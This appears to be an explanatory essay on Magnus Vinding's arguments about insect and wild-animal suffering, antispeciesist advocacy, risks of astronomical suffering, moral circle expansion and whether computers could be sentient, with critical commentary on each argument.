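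Vinding thinks that focusing mainly on insects is probably not the best way for most people to reduce suffering, partly because it could put others off caring about animals at all. He still wants concern for insects, and policies that help them, to be a significant part of what advocates promote.

He also denies that a great many mild pains could add up to something worse than torture. He is concerned instead that some insects may suffer extremely. He asks readers to choose between a day as a chicken in a battery cage and a million days of being reborn as an insect and burned or crushed alive. He doubts that anyone would easily choose the second.

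Vinding also offers some evidence for his view that people care less about small animals. Ants have more than twice as many neurons as lobsters, but he notes that over 80 percent of people in a UK survey thought lobsters could feel pain, while around 56 percent in a US survey thought ants could. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap within the UK survey was about as large, with 83 percent for lobsters and 54 percent for flies.

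### A broader message than veganism

A campaign about what people eat leaves out most of these animals. In December 2016 Vinding published *Animal Advocates Should Focus On Antispeciesism, Not Veganism* on the website of the organisation Sentience Politics. He argued that rejecting speciesism implies veganism and also requires concern for animals whose suffering people did not cause. He also argued that antispeciesism is harder than veganism to confuse with environmentalism or dismiss as a consumer fad.

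He also thought advocates could do more good by promoting the less popular cause. People might give up meat without caring about animals, because raising animals is an inefficient way to produce food and endangers human health. No similar incentive leads them to help animals in the wild. A society could become almost entirely vegan and still be speciesist in other ways.

Vinding's main evidence that the broader message can persuade people comes from Horta, who gave talks in Spanish high schools and handed out questionnaires. Horta reported that most of the students accepted the arguments against speciesism and that veganism was more controversial. When he argued for veganism first, students were less receptive both to it and to the arguments about speciesism.

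Horta also found wide acceptance of helping wild animals, but he asked only about mild examples, such as vaccinating animals, rescuing trapped ones and feeding those at risk of starvation, and not about more radical interventions. The students had also just heard a professor argue for the view he then asked them about, so some may have given the answers they thought he wanted. Vinding calls for replication with larger and more varied groups.

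In 2016, the advocacy group Vegan Outreach compared four booklets. One argued against speciesism, another described the harms farmed animals suffer, and a third promoted eating fewer animal products. Readers of every booklet reduced their consumption of animal products significantly. Readers of the speciesism booklet reduced it most, but the difference between booklets was not statistically significant. Vinding concludes that the case against speciesism works at least roughly as well as the traditional messages. This is a little too strong, since failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The test also measured only what people ate, so it does not show whether any readers came to care about wild animals.

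Vinding has since collected surveys in which people express far more concern for animals than their behaviour suggests. In a 1996 US poll, 67 percent at least partly agreed that an animal's right to live free of suffering is as important as a person's. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 percent said animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation. In the 2017 US survey, more than 60 percent called factory farming one of the most important social issues in the world, and around 40 percent said they would be at least somewhat likely to join a demonstration against it if a friend asked.

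People can agree with a survey statement without acting on it. Only about one in twenty Americans is vegetarian, so most of those who told Gallup that animals should be as free from exploitation as people must also eat meat. Vinding is more hopeful about the results. He thinks many people keep quiet because they don't realise how many others share their concern, and that publicising the surveys would encourage them to speak and politicians to act. Rebecca Niemiec and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in the United States, with widespread public support for animal protection policy alongside pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that one's own view is unusual. These surveys mostly concern farming, animals' rights or their capacity for pain, so they provide little evidence about whether people would support intervention in nature.

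### Why advocates overlook wild animals

Even advocates who accept that wild animals far outnumber farmed animals seldom change what they work on. Vinding offers several psychological explanations in *Ten Biases Against Prioritizing Wild-Animal Suffering*. Our moral feelings respond to wrongdoers, and no one is to blame for the harm a parasite does. We also judge harm that we cause more harshly than harm that we allow. Nearly all the disturbing footage activists see shows farmed animals, although more than 99 percent would show wild animals if the footage reflected their numbers.

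People would also rather help ten individuals out of ten than ten out of a hundred. Any rescue in nature leaves vast numbers of other animals without help, so it can feel pointless even when it does as much good as a rescue elsewhere. Vinding adds that advocates who have faced hostility to veganism expect even more hostility to helping wild animals. He thinks they may be wrong, since most people would not have to give up any habits to support helping wild animals.

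Some of these tendencies are biases only on certain moral views. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and would regard a stronger reaction to factory farming as sound judgment. Vinding is writing for people who already want to reduce suffering impartially, whatever its cause, so they cannot justify the stronger reaction on those grounds.

### Whether people can help, and whether they should

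The most practical objection is that nobody knows how to help wild animals on a large scale without making things worse. Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves argued in 2018 that the problem is intractable. Walker, in *Born to Be Wild*, replies that practical difficulties do not settle whether we ought to intervene if we could, and that the answer will affect how much we spend on learning how to intervene.

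Vinding points out that people already affect huge numbers of wild animals through environmental policy, which campaigners can influence. Advocates can also argue against speciesism and help build a research field. Some direct help is also possible on a fairly large scale. European governments have largely eliminated rabies in foxes by scattering vaccine baits, though mainly to protect people.

He adds that wild animals outnumber farmed animals more than a thousandfold, so the movement's almost exclusive focus on farmed animals would be justified only if their suffering were more than a thousand times as tractable. He thinks it unreasonable to assume such a large difference, but that is not obvious. Campaigners can persuade a supermarket to stop selling eggs from caged hens by a certain date, whereas nobody has a method for improving the lives of even one in a thousand wild fish. Vinding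 argues more convincingly that advocates need not choose, because a message against speciesism also helps farmed animals.

Others think we should leave wild animals alone even if we could help them. The philosopher Clare Palmer defends a version of this view in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010). She argues that we have a duty not to harm any sentient animal, but that our duties to help one usually depend on our relationship with it. People who breed a horse make it dependent on them, and so owe it food and care. They have no such relationship with a wildebeest that drowns while crossing a river.

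Vinding answers that wild animals should not get less consideration just because we did not cause their suffering. Most people would think they had to help a stranger who washed up half-drowned on a beach, even if the stranger came from an island with no links to the outside world and they had done nothing to cause the accident. Palmer would have to explain why the wildebeest is different without appealing to its species, or else say that helping the stranger is admirable but not required, which few people would accept.

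Even on Palmer's view, people have duties to wild animals they have harmed, for example by destroying their habitat. She does not claim that helping other wild animals is always wrong, so she could accept some of the vaccination and rescue that Vinding recommends.

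## Digital minds and future suffering, 2016 to 2026

In his December 2016 article on what advocates should promote, Vinding suggested that anti-speciesism could also lead people to care about sentient beings that are not animals. His example was biologically engineered brains, which might be subjected to a new kind of factory farming. Opposing discrimination among humans already helps people follow the case against speciesism, and he hoped that opposing speciesism would likewise help them see the case for caring about new kinds of minds.

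This psychological prediction has some support. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) present evidence from individuals and whole societies that growing concern for some excluded groups makes concern for others easier. It is uncertain how far this effect would extend, because people have mostly come to care about humans and about animals with faces and voices, which a brain in a tank lacks.

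The logical connection is stronger, because the claim that sentience is enough for moral standing applies directly to beings that belong to no species. Rejecting discrimination by species does not by itself settle how to treat them. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) argues that if sentience is enough, if many kinds of beings might be sentient, and if we should err on the side of caution, then we should treat many beings as having at least some moral standing.

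### Insect farms and animals in space

Vinding became concerned with future beings through the same reasoning about numbers that had led him from farmed animals to wild ones. In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, he suggests that even wild-animal suffering might be small compared with future moral catastrophes. Writers in this field call risks of suffering on an astronomical scale "s-risks". Vinding looks for decisions people are making now that could affect these risks.

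His main example is insect farming. In August 2021 the European Union authorised farmed insects as feed for chickens and pigs. That year it also approved mealworms and migratory locusts for people to eat. It approved house crickets in February 2022, when it was reviewing applications for nine more kinds of insect.

Vinding thinks these approvals somewhat increase the probability that people will one day harm insects and other small beings on an astronomical scale. A ban becomes much harder to win once the industry is large, because it then has investors, lobbyists and customers who regard insects as ordinary food. An early ban might have prevented a series of later decisions. He blames the animal movement for making almost no effort to win such a ban, although the industry's growth was publicly known. Three months before the feed approval, Bollard (2021), who worked on farm animal welfare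 at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that investors and newspapers were promoting insect protein as a green alternative to meat.

The claim that industries are easier to stop when they are small is plausible. The argument linking insect farms on Earth to suffering on an astronomical scale is much weaker. Vinding gives no estimate of the effect, and a society could farm insects for a few decades and then switch to a cheaper protein without any lasting change in its values. Opponents of insect farming do not need this argument, however, because the number of insects on farms would be reason enough to oppose it if insects can suffer.

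Animal suffering could reach an astronomical scale more directly if people took animals to other planets. Vinding calls this one of the least speculative s-risks, since some people already want to spread nature into space and have concrete proposals to do so. Tomasik (2014) discussed making Mars habitable for plants and animals, and directed panspermia, or sending microbes to other planets in the hope that life takes hold there. Vinding thinks wild animals are more likely to spread this way than factory farms, because new technology will probably make factory farms obsolete.

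Small invertebrates are among the animals most likely to travel to space because they may survive extreme conditions better. Vinding notes that fruit flies, crickets and wasps have already been there, and that a spacecraft carrying tardigrades, tiny animals known for their hardiness, crashed on the Moon.

Academic writers have since taken up the issue. In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) argue that people who care about the long-term future should care about all sentient beings in it, and that indifference to animals could help wild-animal suffering spread. In *To seed or not to seed*, Sandberg and Soryl (2025) warn that sending microbes to other planets, known as directed panspermia, could create astronomical suffering if sentient life evolved from them.

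The two routes differ greatly in timing. Life on Earth existed for about three billion years before animals did, so the harm from a probe full of bacteria would be very far in the future, though perhaps impossible to reverse. Settlers on a habitable Mars could bring insects. They might also prefer to enjoy nature in virtual reality, which would be far cheaper than transforming a planet. That would avoid the problem only if the simulated animals felt nothing.

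### How a wider moral circle could add suffering

An obvious response to these risks is moral circle expansion, which means giving more moral consideration to beings who were left out or counted for less. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* (2018), Vinding argues that this could backfire, because people who value a kind of being may want more of them to exist.

He quotes Tomasik's observation that most people who care about wild animals in a general way want to preserve their habitats, which would also preserve the suffering there. People who care about digital minds might likewise want to create as many happy ones as possible, and so risk creating many that suffer. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, already include animals in their moral circle, yet many of them accept farming animals that have good lives, and some think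 that most animals on factory farms might have such lives.

Better treatment of digital minds could go along with more suffering in total, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a society that cares nothing for digital minds creates a million of them as workers, and half of them, 500,000, suffer badly. Another society values such minds and treats them well, so only one in 100 suffers badly, but it creates 100 million because it thinks their existence is good. A million of its digital minds suffer badly, twice as many as in the first society.

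Whether concern has this effect depends on why the beings exist. Farmers raise broiler chickens because people want cheap meat, so more concern for chickens should mean fewer of them. More concern for elephants usually means more elephants. Digital minds created for their labour would be like the chickens, and those created because people thought such lives worth living would be like the elephants. Vinding thinks there is a low but still significant probability that a narrower moral circle would lead to less suffering for the excluded beings. He does not say how he would estimate this probability.

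He still thinks that expanding the moral circle is good on average, when each possible outcome is weighted by its likelihood. But he considers it less reliable than promoting suffering-focused ethics, views that give special priority to reducing suffering. He thinks it best to do both, because people who cared deeply about suffering only within a narrow circle would ignore most of those who suffer, and people with a wide circle might still let the beings inside it suffer enormously if they didn't give priority to reducing suffering.

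The two aims may also support each other. In his 2022 essay on insects, Vinding suggests that people who include invertebrates in their moral circle see far more severe suffering in the world, which can deepen their concern about it.

### Whether happiness can outweigh suffering

Vinding worries mainly about views on which enough happiness can make up for extreme suffering. He illustrates this worry with two principles from his book *Effective Altruism*. Under the strict principle, we would not allow a single instance of the worst forms of suffering in exchange for any amount of happiness. Under the permissive one, we would allow one day of such suffering for every ten years of the most sublime happiness.

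He then imagines that humanity settles space and that 10³⁰ beings live there over the whole future, for 100 years each. The permissive principle gives the following result:

- Total years lived: 10³⁰ × 100 = 10³²
- Share of that time in extreme suffering: one day in ten years, or about 1/3,650
- Years of extreme suffering allowed: 10³² ÷ 3,650 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸

Even if we demanded 10¹⁵ times as much happiness for each day of suffering, the principle would still allow about 27 trillion years of suffering.

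The distribution of this suffering matters a great deal. If the 27 trillion years were spread evenly, each being would suffer for less than a billionth of a second, too short a time to notice, but the same total could fill 270 billion lives of 100 years with only the worst suffering. That is more than twice the number of humans ever born. The calculation gives the most suffering the principle would permit, not a forecast of how much there would be.

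Someone who accepts such trade-offs can point out that the same future contains nearly 10³² years of bliss. The strict principle also seems to rule out bringing any new generation into existence, because some members of any large future population will suffer terribly. Few people would accept this implication. Most of us do not think parents do wrong by taking a small risk that their child will have an agonising illness.

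The permissive principle seems hardest to defend when one being suffers and another gets the happiness. People often accept pain for their own later good, as when they agree to surgery. But if a few beings in a future world suffer for their whole lives, they get none of the bliss that is supposed to make up for it. In his 2020 essay on eating animals, Vinding says that the idea of a "net positive" life needs thorough examination, especially in such cases. This objection is weaker if everyone has the same ten terrible days in an otherwise blissful century. Many people might choose such a life in advance, although someone in the middle of those ten days might want to reverse the choice.

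The philosopher R. N. Smart raised a well-known objection to giving suffering so much priority. He argued in 1958 that if minimising suffering were our only duty, a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do so. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges acts only by the total amount of suffering, but less of one for those suffering-focused views that also include a duty not to kill.

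### Anthis's case and a sceptic's reply

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the think tank Sentience Institute, is more optimistic about widening the moral circle. In *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, Anthis (2018) compares this work with AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI behave as its designers want. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, favour alignment work because they see it as a way to prevent human extinction. Vinding was among those who gave feedback on the essay.

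Preventing extinction is very valuable if the future will be very good, but Anthis puts the expected value of the far future close to zero. Powerful beings have always used weaker ones, and he expects future ones to use sentient beings for labour, experiments, entertainment or threats. Many of these sentient beings might not look like anything people care about. One of his examples is a sophisticated asteroid-mining program with no facial expressions. Such beings could also suffer intensely, because punishment may motivate workers better than reward.

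Anthis adds that expansion could affect a wider range of outcomes. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the best possible future 100 and the worst −100. Preventing extinction could then gain at most 100, whereas a change in values that turned the worst future into the best would gain 200. This comparison has little practical use, as Anthis largely accepts, because a real campaign would shift the probabilities only slightly. He thinks the strongest argument against his position is that progress may be easier in technical research than in social change.

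Anthis and Vinding both want to prevent futures full of suffering, but they would judge some outcomes differently. Anthis weighs happiness against suffering largely as effective altruists who are hopeful about the future usually do. If people came to care about digital minds and created vast numbers of mostly happy ones, he could count that as a very good outcome, whereas Vinding's judgment would depend on how many of them were in agony.

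A sceptical commenter on Anthis's essay argues that moral circle expansion may be neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to go well. Speciesist designers might still build an AI that learned values without repeating their moral mistakes. The commenter also thinks that effective altruists' work on moral circle expansion was poorly suited to preventing AI disasters.

An AI that simply did what its speciesist owners wanted would treat animals as they do, so the hope about designers depends on their aiming at something better than their own current preferences. The complaint about existing work is more damaging, including to Vinding's stepping-stone argument, because a campaign about pigs is an indirect way to protect artificial minds. Anthis and Paez's evidence that concern spreads from one group to another is a partial answer to that complaint.

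### Whether a computer could suffer

The concern about digital minds combines the ethical claim that any being that can suffer matters, whatever it is made of, with the factual claim that a computer could suffer. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise separate uncertainty about which entities are conscious from uncertainty about the ethical implications of consciousness. Vinding accepts the ethical claim and doubts the factual one, at least for computers of the present kind. This is consistent with his anti-speciesism, because a machine that feels nothing has no interests to neglect.

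In 2021, Vinding interviewed David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, about whether computers can be conscious. In *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, Pearce first explains why many people expect conscious computers. They reason that a computer can in principle perform any well-defined mental task, and that its material makes no difference to the program it runs. If a computer could reproduce everything a brain does, it seems arbitrary to them to say that only carbon can support a mind.

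Pearce's own argument begins with the unity of experience. Someone at a football match sees many players at once, as parts of one scene. People with simultanagnosia, a rare condition, see only one object at a time. The binding problem is to explain how a brain made of billions of separate cells produces a single scene. Pearce also assumes physicalism, the view that physics describes everything there is, so he rejects the idea that a mind appears as something extra once enough parts interact.

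Vinding summarises the argument in four steps, and Pearce accepts the summary:

1. We have unified minds.
2. The mental and the physical are the same thing under two descriptions.
3. A unified mind must therefore also be a unified physical state.
4. Only quantum coherent states, in which the parts form one indivisible physical whole, are unified enough.

A digital computer works with separate bits and would fail this test. Pearce says that even if every bit had a tiny speck of experience, running a program would not join the specks into someone who could suffer. More speed, more complexity or a neural network design would not change this. He proposes that brains join such specks through quantum coherence. He calls this a conjecture that experiments could refute, and admits that many researchers would find it ridiculous.

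Vinding agrees with much of this. In principle, someone could build a computer out of colliding billiard balls, or out of lighthouses exchanging signals over hundreds of kilometres. He finds it very hard to believe that such a system could have one unified mind. It is also unclear where that mind would be, or how many minds there would be, since the same signals could belong to many different computations.

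But he does not commit to the fourth step, and asks why synchronised electromagnetic fields could not unify a mind. Pearce replies that he has no idea how ordinary, separate neurons could produce a unified mind. Vinding points out that someone could accept the first three steps, stay undecided about quantum coherence, and still think that today's digital computers are unlikely to have unified minds because their architecture is so different from a brain's.

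The lighthouse example is less decisive than it seems. Billions of cells passing chemicals across tiny gaps would also seem unlikely to have a mind if we did not know that brains do. Pearce recognises this, so he turns to quantum physics. But physicists generally expect quantum coherence across neurons in a warm brain to break down in less than a trillionth of a second. It is hard to see how such brief states could make up an experience that lasts for seconds.

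The third step is also open to doubt. An experience might be unified because the brain can use sights, sounds and memories together to guide speech and action, and separate parts could do that. Pearce would probably answer that this explains what a person does but not how the scene feels. Nobody has settled that dispute, even for human brains.

Some artificial minds might be able to suffer even if digital computers cannot. In *Does digital or "traditional" sentience dominate in expectation?*, Vinding argues that most future sentient beings may be artificial without being digital. For example, people might build computers from living neurons or develop the small clumps of brain tissue that laboratories already grow. Pearce agrees that some artificial networks of living neurons could suffer. The engineered brains in Vinding's 2016 article are therefore a stronger example than computers of artificial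 minds that could suffer. Vinding also recommends the term "artificial sentience", so that people who doubt digital sentience do not dismiss the whole issue.

Experts remain divided over whether AI could be conscious. In one survey, a majority gave at least even odds that AI systems with subjective experience could emerge by 2050. But Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation.

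### Acting without knowing the long-term effects

Vinding's arguments about insect farms, space and the moral circle all depend on predictions about the distant future. Some philosophers think we are clueless about that future, meaning we cannot tell whether any action will make it better or worse. In two recent essays responding to a 2025 debate, Vinding says he is not convinced but asks what would follow if they were right.

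In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding imagines someone who gives 95 percent weight to a view that counts all consequences and 5 percent to a view that counts only those we can realistically assess. If we are clueless about long-term consequences, the first view gives no guidance, so the person can follow the second. In one of his illustrative models, 99 percent of the value we can expect to influence lies within the next 700 years.

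This works only if the view with 95 percent of the weight gives no reason at all to prefer one action over another. If it gave even a slight reason, the vast number of future beings could easily make that reason outweigh everything the other view recommends. A person with a faint hunch about the effects of space settlement would then be making long-term predictions again.

The companion essay, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, relies less on consequences. Vinding imagines a general who can stop his soldiers from torturing people but cannot foresee the effects centuries later. A compassionate person would stop them anyway. He adds that it would be more virtuous to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save ten, even if we had no idea which choice would lead to less suffering overall. The virtue-based approach is clear in these cases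 because the victims are known and the numbers are easy to compare. It is much less helpful to an organisation choosing between a campaign against insect farms and research on artificial minds that may never exist.
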